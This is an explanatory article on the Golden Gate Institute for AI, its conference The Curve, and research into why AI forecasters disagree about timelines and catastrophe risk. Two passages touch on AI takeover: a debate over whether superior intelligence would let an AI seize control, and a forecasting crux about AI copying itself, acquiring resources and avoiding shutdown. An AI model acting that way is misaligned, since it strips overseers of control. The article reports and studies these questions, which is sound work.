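# The Golden Gate Institute for AI and its strategy of clarifying where AI camps disagree

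## The institute, the camps and the case for mapping disagreements

The Golden Gate Institute for AI is a nonprofit think tank in San Francisco that brings together people with opposing positions on artificial intelligence and tries to explain to everyone else where they differ and why. Many organizations in AI policy instead campaign for a position, such as stricter safety rules or faster development. The institute runs The Curve, an annual invitation-only conference in Berkeley, and publishes a newsletter, Second Thoughts.

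Three people founded the institute in 2025. Steve Newman, the chairman and president, co-founded several software companies, including Writely, which became Google Docs. In his Roots of Progress Institute profile, *Steve Newman*, he writes that he "fell down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, the chief executive, previously ran a social impact venture capital fund and advised nonprofits on AI. Rachel Weinberg, the director of events, founded and ran the first Curve in November 2024.

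Newman announced the venture in his newsletter, until then called *Am I Stronger Yet?*. Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* describes two activities. The first is convening events, for which the staff choose a topic, pick the participants and prepare the discussion. The second, which Newman calls "accessible analysis", is presenting ideas that circulate among AI specialists to a broad audience without dumbing them down. The writing draws on discussions at the events. The institute covers the pace of AI development, its economic effects, its consequences for democracy and governance, and ways to realize its benefits. The Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy, has given it $450,000 in core support.

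### The camps

People in the AI debate tend to sort one another into camps. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want strong precautions. Skeptics doubt that AI will soon become transformative or catastrophically dangerous. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI and society to adopt it quickly, with few restrictions. Someone can be both a skeptic and an accelerationist, because the first label describes a forecast and the second a policy preference.

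Many people don't fit into any camp. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used to run Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In an April 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, they sounded skeptical when they put the full automation of remote work well into the future and rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. But they also expected explosive economic growth, and they had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd rejects the division into camps altogether. In *What's up with AI* (2025), he complained that the contest of "the boosters vs. the doomers" draws attention away from present problems such as surveillance, income disparity and the erosion of trust in institutions.

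Observers also group the people in the AI debate differently. The journalist Andy Mills, in Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), lists doomers, accelerationists and "scouts", who think society must prepare, but no camp for skeptics. The Golden Gate Institute for AI divides people by occupation on its mission page, listing industry leaders, safety researchers, security experts, civil society groups, policymakers and academics. It says these groups "work in parallel" and have too few places to talk candidly.

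### What counts as a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger disputed claim. More precisely, a question is a crux for someone if her confidence in the larger claim would be very different after a yes than after a no. The answer to the same question may not change her opponent's view.

*AI Timelines* provides an example of this. In November 2023 Oliver Habryka moderated a three-hour written dialogue about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The participants were Erdil, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. They discussed transfer learning, the use of skills from one domain in an unfamiliar one, as when a system trained on one genre of video game quickly picks up another. Erdil said that a convincing demonstration of this would bring him substantially closer to the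 short-timelines view, and Cotra would have moved too. It was not a crux for Kokotajlo, because he expected AI to speed up AI research even without that ability.

Most things people argue about are not cruxes. "AI timelines" is a topic, and two people can spend hours arguing within it about a benchmark score that would change neither person's forecast. Other disagreements are about values. Two people may agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much risk to accept for a faster cure for cancer. Some disputes are only about words. The programmer Simon Willison had just accepted 2025 as the year of AI "agents" when he heard the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy say that agents would take a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) attributed the disagreement to definitions, since Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one could hire.

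Identifying what both sides already accept helps narrow down where they disagree. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by forecasters who expect very fast progress and skeptics who expect slow change. They agree that AI will remain a "normal technology" until the arrival of strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Their remaining disagreement is about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

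The institute does not use the word "crux" when it describes itself. The word is common among forecasters and on the forum LessWrong, where Habryka's dialogue appeared. Newman writes of "identifying fundamental questions that underlie disagreements" both on the newsletter's About page and in the founding announcement. On its mission page, the institute refers to "key points of agreement and disagreement" and hopes that people will "move beyond polarized debates to find common ground". These phrases are looser than the definition above. Answering a fundamental question might not change anyone's mind, and finding common ground is a more ambitious aim than explaining why there is none.

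### Three years or thirty

Newman's announcement starts with two conflicting forecasts. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arriving in as little as three years. At almost the same time, Patel released *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas. Newman, who has spent forty years in technology and follows AI daily, wrote that he did not understand how the two forecasts related.

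Headlines account for part of the gap. When Patel asked when AI could completely replace a remote worker, Erdil answered "around 2045", twenty years away, and Besiroglu thought it would happen somewhat sooner. The thirty-year figure does have a basis in a podcast released three weeks earlier, in which Erdil and Barnett compared forecasts and Erdil gave "maybe 30 years" for AI that could do any remote job. The ten-year difference between Erdil's two statements in one month suggests that these forecasts are imprecise. On the other side, the three-year figure came from a scenario. Lifland's own median at the time for a "superhuman coder", a milestone well short of superintelligence, was 2030, as he recalls in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

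Agreeing on definitions resolves less of the disagreement than one might hope. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so comparing both sides' forecasts for the same milestone should widen the gap. How much it widens depends on the time between the two milestones. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives even odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Erdil's bar was unusually high, however, since he meant "literally everything" that a person can do remotely. The 2023 dialogue allows a cleaner comparison because all three participants estimated when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were still far apart, at 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

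So the dispute is mostly empirical. Besiroglu argued to Patel that over about ten years, the computing power behind the largest AI models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI gained a major new competence roughly every three years: first games, then language, then reasoning. He said AI still lacks several competences, including coherence over long tasks and the ability to act independently, but computing power can grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI takes up a sizable share of world output. He therefore expects the missing competences to take a long time to arrive.

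The *AI 2027* side argues that AI does not need every competence on the list to begin with, because once it can automate AI research, the rest will follow quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the AI Futures Project, puts the start of this self-improvement loop two to ten years away. Erdil replies that research takes more skills than people assume, and that better software has depended heavily on growing computing power for experiments, which extra AI researchers do not supply. Whether automated research would speed up progress without matching growth in computing power therefore seems to be a crux for both sides.

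The 2023 dialogue shows how much of the disagreement lies there. Kokotajlo sketched a six-step story, and for each step, each participant estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the story up to that step.

| Events so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| The same model, now a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
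| A larger model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker; lab staff are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the research work at its own lab | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil widens from 44 percentage points to 60 over the first four steps, then closes completely at the fifth. Almost all of their disagreement therefore appeared to be about the change from a very useful assistant to a system that does research by itself, but some of it came from the ambiguous wording of the fifth step. When another participant asked Erdil why he had jumped to 95%, it turned out that he had read the step as AI running essentially the whole lab. If it only did the research, he said, he might change his estimate just a little, or not at all.

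Besiroglu told Patel some observations that would separate the two views. One was an AI that could play an arbitrary new video game to the end, where the game was released after the AI's training ended and so it had no tutorials to learn from. Another was OpenAI revenue of around $500 billion; $100 billion would not have changed his mind much. Erdil told Barnett that he had already shortened his forecast for remote work from 40 years to 30 since 2023, and that unexpectedly fast revenue growth was probably his most informative evidence.

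The evidence on the speed of research itself is less clear. Kokotajlo's central estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is that AI doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, and he thinks full automation of coding would correspond to a speedup of about twenty times. His inputs for the present speedup range from 1.04, the low end of a study by the evaluation group METR, to 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey. By his and his co-authors' own grading, progress is running at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That is much faster than the median future Erdil described in 2023. But it does not yet settle the main question, because Erdil always expected AI to help engineers and denied only that this would set off a rapid feedback loop.

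Other differences would be hard to settle with an experiment by next year. One crux between Erdil and Cotra is how far to trust forecasting models built around computing power. Erdil is wary of any argument with a wild conclusion, and in 2023 he gave only even odds that such models captured most of what matters. He said that if he had trusted them fully, he would have ended up roughly where Cotra was.

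### The theory of change

Newman's announcement contains a theory of change, meaning an account of how the institute's activities lead to the result it wants, though he does not set it out in steps. In his view, experts contradict each other, and the confusion produces needless fights and bad decisions. He attributes much of it to groups living in separate bubbles. He argues that well-prepared conversation reveals the sources of disagreement, and that published syntheses then help decision-makers. He points readers to his earlier essay, *Grounding the Conversation About AI*, for more on the confusion and on cooperation as the remedy.

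Experts clearly contradict each other in the forecasts above, even after corrections for headlines and definitions. The harm this does is harder to establish. Newman's example of a bad decision is the failure to adopt basic transparency measures for AI, but he does not show that confusion caused it. A company that dislikes disclosure has reason to oppose such rules whatever it believes about timelines. The journalist Derek Thompson gives some support to the idea that beliefs drive policy. He thinks the most urgent arguments over AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is a "normal" technology. If he is right, clearer beliefs would change the policy debate. But this is a commentator's interpretation, not a documented case of a law that failed because of misunderstanding.

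Erdil and Barnett are an awkward case for the claim about bubbles. They shared an office and worked on the same research team, with the same data and models, but their forecasts were far apart. When they asked each other how long it would be until economic growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil's median was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Kokotajlo, however, began the 2023 dialogue by admitting that he did not understand Erdil's views "very well at all yet", though both men had spent hundreds of hours on the same question. Experts can read each other's work and still not know the reasons for each other's views. The premise is more plausible if the camps lack patient questioning, which contact between them makes possible but does not guarantee.

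The dialogue is again the best evidence here for the power of conversation, though the institute had no part in it. In three hours, the participants found that transfer learning mattered to some of them and not to others, and they exposed an ambiguity that had hidden a disagreement. But Habryka judged that the differences he had identified between Kokotajlo and Cotra probably explained "some but not most" of the gap between their forecasts. The three participants were also forecasters used to stating their beliefs as probabilities, which a lobbyist or a senator may be unwilling to do.

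Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* is an example of the kind of synthesis Newman has in mind. In it, he analyzes *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI's large effects will take decades. He concludes that their case "mostly boils down to one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected several errors in a draft, which is good reason to trust the summary. But their review isn't evidence that the piece changed any decision-maker's choice, and the founding announcement, which relies on testimonials from conference guests, gives no example of that either.

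### Disputes that evidence would not settle

The main objection to the strategy is that many fights over AI come from interests or values rather than confusion. Erdil and Besiroglu own a company whose prospects depend on automating work, and Patel disclosed that he had invested in it. Staff at AI companies and safety organizations also have careers that depend on particular pictures of the future. Because their values differ, a safety advocate and an accelerationist could agree that a project carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a good chance of curing several diseases, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Winograd's complaint is largely about priorities, and a better forecast of superintelligence would not answer it. Mapping a conflict of interest as if it were an intellectual puzzle could also help whichever side gains from delay.

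The best reply is that people must first know which kind of dispute they are in. If they disagree about a fact, they can look for a test or agree on what to watch. If they disagree about a word, they can define it. If they want different things, more research will not help, and they need to bargain, vote or regulate. Newman's division of the skeptical case into a prediction and a choice is useful because people can monitor the prediction and treat the choice as a matter for policy. Asking for cruxes can also help identify the kind of dispute, since someone who can't name any observation that would prove them wrong may be defending something other than a forecast. Besiroglu named such observations even though he had a company at stake.

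This reply supports a more limited claim than Newman's. Sorting disagreements correctly will show that some fights are necessary. It also depends on people reporting honestly what would change their minds, and they have less reason to do that when they have more to lose.

It also leaves disputes that are neither about a single question of fact nor about values. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, daily.dev's summary of the pair's own guide, reports that they find middle ground hard to reach because the two sides make fundamentally different assumptions about cause and effect in technology and society. In such a dispute, many assumptions support one another, and each side can explain a surprising result by adjusting one of them. Two honest people who want the same future could therefore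 search carefully for a crux and not find one.

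## How the conference and the newsletter put the strategy into practice

People in different AI camps seldom question each other patiently unless someone arranges it, so the institute organizes events for that purpose. The largest is The Curve, a conference that lasts two and a half days. The staff also hold smaller workshops, and Newman and his colleagues use the newsletter, Second Thoughts, to explain the arguments to people who did not attend.

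### Choosing the participants

The organizers of The Curve, the Golden Gate Institute for AI's conference, choose everyone who attends. People can apply or recommend a colleague, and the staff select for a mix of "views, expertise, and spheres of influence", according to the 2026 conference website. They promise that attendees will include tech executives and labor leaders, as well as accelerationists and safety advocates. Journalists go through the same application process and wear a press badge. Attendees are all supposed to expect AI to be transformative, which rules out the most thorough skeptics.

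Prices for 2026 depended on who was paying and when.

| Ticket | Early (to July 1) | Regular (to August 21) | Late (to September 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $450 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Institutional | $750 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Supporter | $2,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

A ticket covers seven meals and 24-hour access to the venue. The institute offers further discounts to people who cannot afford the full price and, in rare cases, helps with travel. It asks sponsors to help pay for this.

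### What the format is for

The organizers encourage attendees to skip sessions to talk in pairs and small groups. A roster helps attendees find the people they most need to meet. The venue has nooks for conversation and stays open late, so people can continue a good argument after the next session starts. The sessions are mostly workshops, debates and fireside chats. Most talks lead into office hours, where listeners who disagree can question the speaker at length. In Second Thoughts' call for participants, *The Curve 2025* (2025), the organizers also asked attendees to propose sessions and listed questions they wanted someone to address.

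One conference track runs under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The rule is meant to let speakers go beyond their public positions. For example, an AI company's policy chief could admit a doubt that the company would not publish.

Anonymity makes the results harder to use afterwards. Eli Pariser attended the 2025 conference and explains in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that his sourcing is vague in places because some sessions were off the record. He reports that "a senior lab official" said AI wrote 90% of the code at one leading company. Another participant told him that such claims were a poor guide to other businesses, because AI companies know best how to fit models to their own needs. This is a useful disagreement, but readers cannot find out who the two people were or what either had at stake.

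### What people debated

At the first conference, Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center and later a White House adviser, took part in a debate on liability for AI models. Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm, and people usually disagree about how much the developer should pay. The founding announcement in Second Thoughts includes Ball's praise for the quality of the conversation but none of the arguments, so it is not evidence that the debaters found a crux.

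Pariser reports that in a 2025 debate with the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disputed the premise that superior intelligence would be enough for an AI to take over the world. Lee argued that the world is too chaotic for that, and that other vigilant AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent, would be trying to stop it. This is close to a crux, because someone who came to believe that intelligence does not readily turn into power would probably worry less about takeover, even if she expected superintelligence soon. Pariser found Lee compelling and says he leans toward Lee's view, so he is not a neutral judge of who won.

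In the 2025 session closest to the institute's stated method, Sayash Kapoor and Kokotajlo discussed what they agreed on. Both thought that the size of coding tasks AI can complete on its own might quadruple within a year, and that there was a wide gap between progress in the lab and use in the outside world. They still disagreed about whether AI would soon start to improve itself, as Kokotajlo and Erdil had in 2023. The following month, the two sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

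*A Coalition For The Future*, a guest post on Second Thoughts, describes a "grand bargain" that dominated many backroom conversations in 2025. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get a federal law overriding the state AI laws they detest. Neither side would have to change its mind. A conference that brings both sides together can therefore be useful even when their dispute is over what they want, though helping them bargain is different from explaining why they disagree.

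### How The Curve changed from 2024 to 2026

Newman's announcement put attendance at the first edition at "several hundred people", but the later call for participants gives 220. The 2025 edition took place on October 3–5, with the funding platform Manifund as co-host. The organizers planned for 250 people, and about 350 came. The third edition took place on October 2–4, 2026. Eli Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, puts attendance at "a few hundred", which is too imprecise to show whether the event was still growing.

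The conference's questions also changed. Casey Newton's account of the first edition, Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, says the questions discussed in 2024 included whether AI poses an existential threat, whether to slow or speed up its development, and when, if ever, governments should regulate it. The camps formed around these questions. On the 2026 website, the organizers ask how AI will reshape work and power, how to keep nations secure and how to share the gains widely.

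Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed the change after the second conference. He recalled that the first had been billed as "doomers vs. accelerationists", and he described the second, borrowing from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, as a meeting of Washington and San Francisco types. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar point in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, writing that the event helps policy people in Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. If they are right, by 2025 the conference was at least partly a place where one group briefed another. That could still improve decisions, but by giving people information they lacked rather than by addressing their disagreements.

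The 2026 guest list follows the same pattern. The speakers announced in advance included two members of Congress, five people from state legislatures and governments, and the president of the service workers' union SEIU. *Past editions*, the institute's selection of participants from the first two years, lists no state officials, but it already includes Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Joe Allen, a fierce critic of AI from the populist right.

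### From a dinner to a published list

The workshops are smaller and more directed. The staff choose the topic and guests, then do background research so they can steer the discussion toward a goal, and they publish the results as often as they can. Newman's announcement says the institute had already held several of these workshops, and it links to a piece that came out of one, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*.

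In that post, Newman complains that people predict AI will be able to do everything humans do, but nobody in the field has described what humans do. He raised the question at a dinner with seven main guests, whom he identifies only by their jobs. They included a senior employee of a leading AI lab, an economist, the founder of a company building AI agents and a venture capitalist.

The post goes from jobs to tasks, and from tasks to abilities. One of the tasks is planning a child's summer, which involves hundreds of constraints and a slow conversation with camps, relatives and other parents. Newman asks where an AI would fail at such tasks and groups the failures under six missing abilities:

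- managing complexity
- planning and monitoring its own work, including knowing what it does not know
- learning and memory
- finding and weighing outside information
- judgment
- creativity and insight

The guests then discussed what it would take to close these gaps. A better prompt might close some of them, while others might need a larger model or a fundamentally new design. They did not settle this for most of the list, but they broadly agreed that the gaps in learning and memory would be among the last to close and would require significant advances in how AI systems are built.

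This work gives readers useful questions to ask people who predict AGI, but it hardly shows where those people disagree and does not explain why. Newman chose guests from different occupations, and he reports questions and a consensus without saying that anyone held opposing views.

The list describes the AI models of early 2025. Newman could not give readers an easy way to track progress on it. He noted that very difficult tests such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam do not capture these fuzzier skills, and he knew of no benchmark that required insightful writing, judgment or continuous learning.

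At The Curve that October, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave reasons why AI's abilities might stay uneven permanently. According to Pariser, she argued that AI's work is easier to check on some tasks than on others, and that for many tasks it is hard to give a chatbot all the context it needs. Her point about context fits the dinner guests' emphasis on learning and memory. Newman's post compares an AI agent to a personal assistant on their first day, who may not be much use until they learn their employer's preferences.

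### The newsletter as a map

Much of what Second Thoughts publishes doesn't compare positions. After the 2025 conference, it ran three posts by attendees and a collection of shorter reflections, and the institute put videos of the recorded talks online. The attendees' posts include their own opinions. Pariser, for instance, thinks researchers should worry less about aligning single models and more about governing societies of them.

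The founding announcement provides the clearest test of the newsletter's method. In it, Newman said he was working on a post that would contrast four works: *AI 2027*, the interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, *AI as Normal Technology* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In 2025, Second Thoughts published two posts, each on one work. *When Decades Become Days* covers *AI 2027*, and *Lab vs. Life* covers Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Neither examines the other two works in detail. Newman had begun with his puzzlement over timelines of three years versus thirty, but the posts left out the thirty-year side. *Lab vs. Life* instead covers a different argument for slow progress, based on how technologies spread rather than on Besiroglu's count of missing competences and remaining computing power.

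In the first post, Newman identifies four assumptions that *AI 2027* depends on. AI must greatly accelerate its own development. Its abilities must become well-rounded, whereas today it excels at some tasks and fails at similar ones. All this must happen inside the lab, with little feedback from real use. And people must start the process without much help from AI.

Newman works through the first assumption with numbers. By the end of the scenario, AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI's help, making about a decade of progress every day and a half. Most of this research consists of experiments, in which researchers train a model with some change and see whether it improves. Newman suggests how smaller gains could multiply. If AI chose experiments ten times better, learned five times as much from each, avoided the bugs that waste half of them and needed a twenty-fifth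 of the computing power, the speedup would be 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500. He writes that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

The fourth assumption is that a "superhuman coder" would speed up progress fivefold. Automating 80% of engineers' work might make them five times as productive, since they would have only a fifth of it left to do. Overall progress would speed up less, because it also depends on chips and data, which stay the same. Newman concludes that a fivefold speedup needs either much more automation than that or some other advantage, such as better judgment about which experiments to run. He adds a fifth assumption, that almost nothing goes wrong on the way. Kokotajlo pointed out that this restates the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. The model behind *AI 2027* already includes terms for unexpected delays, but Newman leaves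 open whether they are large enough.

Side by side, the two posts show where the works diverge.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Automated research inside AI companies | A loop between research and everyday use |
| How much real-world feedback does AI need? | Little | A great deal, so each advance waits for deployment |
| How far can AI surpass people? | Far, at every cognitive task | Not far in many areas, such as forecasting and persuasion |
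| Who stays in charge? | People quickly give AI more autonomy | People keep supervising it |

Most of these rows reflect disagreement over whether AI can become broadly capable without learning from the world. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the question with two systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of play against itself. Waymo's driverless cars have taken about two decades, because engineers must test each version on real streets. In the earlier post, Newman had mentioned that idle Waymos in a San Francisco parking lot began honking at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody on the development team had foreseen. The two forecasts differ over whether most work resembles chess or driving, and whether an AI that has mastered the chess-like tasks would quickly learn the others. Lifland told Newman he expects skills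 learned on large coding projects to transfer in this way.

Newman is much less specific about what evidence would decide the matter. He calls the assumptions in the first post "the factors to watch for", and he ends the second by advising readers to watch whether AI's abilities are "speeding to infinity" or developing normally. He also suggests monitoring how closely people supervise AI. He attaches no date, threshold or experiment to these suggestions. Besiroglu's answers to Patel, which involve a new video game and a revenue figure, would be easier to check. Newman doesn't name deciding evidence in the dinner post either, and he closes it by asking readers which tasks would be hardest for current AI systems, and why.

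*Lab vs. Life* contains one prediction that people can check, which comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. A forecasting contest between AI systems and such teams would test this. If the AI systems won clearly and repeatedly, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their two examples of tasks with little room to improve on human performance. If the systems stalled at the human level, that would suggest the limit is real.

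## Whether finding the source of a disagreement narrows it

Nobody appears to have run a controlled evaluation of the institute's work, for example by comparing people who attended The Curve with similar people who did not. The closest tests come from other organizations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had 22 people argue about AI risk for eight weeks and measured how much their views changed. Two years later, a Georgetown research center brought rival experts together to look for predictions they disagreed on.

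### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually accurate record, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the groups had not understood each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why the groups still disagreed. Their 2024 paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes this adversarial collaboration, meaning joint research by people who disagree.

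The participants were eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to under a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They wrote to each other on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

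The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups knew, for instance, that the skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill all humans and gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence only moderate. But that evidence counts against the hope that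 opponents will converge once they understand each other. If the goal is only to explain a disagreement, the project did fairly well.

### How to score a crux

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated two scores:

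- **Value of information** is how far learning the answer would move one person's forecast on average, given the odds that person puts on each answer.
- **Value of discrimination** is how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people on average. The score is negative if the answer would push them apart.

Both scores use logarithms, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

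A question can do well on one score and badly on the other. In an invented example, A and B disagree about the risk of catastrophe and are considering whether some event E will happen.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that E happens | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk if E happens | 30% | 0.3% | 29.7 |
| Risk if E does not happen | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Risk overall, today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 |

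E matters a lot to A, whose forecast will move ten points whatever happens. But by A's odds, the expected gap afterwards is 0.5 × 29.7 + 0.5 × 9.9 = 19.8 points, almost the same as today. A's forecast of 20% is already the average of the two forecasts A might end up with, so A cannot expect to move toward B, and B hardly moves.

B gives E only a 10% chance and thinks A will have to lower their estimate if it doesn't happen, so B expects a gap of 0.1 × 29.7 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 11.88 points. When two people's odds differ like this, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the odds. Here that gives E a 25% chance and makes the expected gap 14.85 points. If E happens, though, A and B will be further apart than when they started.

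### The best cruxes in the study

For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The pair with the median score, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, began 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake's forecast was about 0.2% whatever METR found. Yael's was 22.9%, and would rise to 30.5% after such a finding or fall to 19.4% without one. Combining their odds gives the finding about a 22% chance. A simple weighted average then gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, using their logarithmic measure, report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a 5.35% reduction in the disagreement.

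Most of that convergence would come if 2030 passed without METR making the finding, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 22.78%. The finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

Other questions would drive the groups apart, most of all whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. A convener might therefore achieve more by persuading one respected member of a camp than by presenting the whole camp with its opponents'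 best arguments, though this is only an inference from how people predicted they would react.

The study did trace much of the disagreement to different expectations about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

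The study was small and had no comparison group. It tested the cruxes one at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap. The skeptics' low starting forecasts also limited how much they could expect to raise them. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and the participants may answer differently now.

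### A search that came up empty

In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research. The participants included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. According to the joint essay that Asterisk later published, they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years but to their surprise found none, though they still disagreed "wildly" about the long term.

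This makes the dispute harder to settle, because if both sides predict the same events for the next three years, those events cannot show which side forecasts better. The organizers of the 2022 tournament had also noticed that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

In *When AI Builds AI*, the official report on the workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) explain why new evidence might not help much either. Participants kept talking past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some expected each gain in AI to speed up research further, as in *AI 2027*. Others expected the tasks AI could not do to slow the whole process, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that progress required.

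Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be difficult to use evidence to decide in advance whether AI progress will be fast or slow. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see clumsy software that engineers will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the second group sees acceleration, and the first sees companies finishing the easy tasks before they hit a wall.

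They are more hopeful about the narrower question of whether an AI that is good at AI research would also be good at other things. Researchers could measure how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and whether skills it learns in simulation carry over to the real world. Abilities developed in the lab could spread quickly if an AI needs little data, but society would have more time to prepare if it needs a lot of data or slow trial and error.

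### From the workshop to a joint essay

Carlini talked further with members of both camps at The Curve and elsewhere. He then brought them together and wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the others revised until it represented their views. It came out on November 12, 2025.

The institute had a limited part in this. It hosted some of the conversations, and Newman was one of six people whom the CSET report marks as workshop co-organizers or lead drafters. But CSET held the workshop, and Carlini did the brokering. The essay is a good example of what the institute hopes for, and The Curve may have contributed to it, though nobody can tell whether the essay would have appeared without the conference.

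In Asterisk, the authors agree on several forecasts:

- AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028.
- It may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

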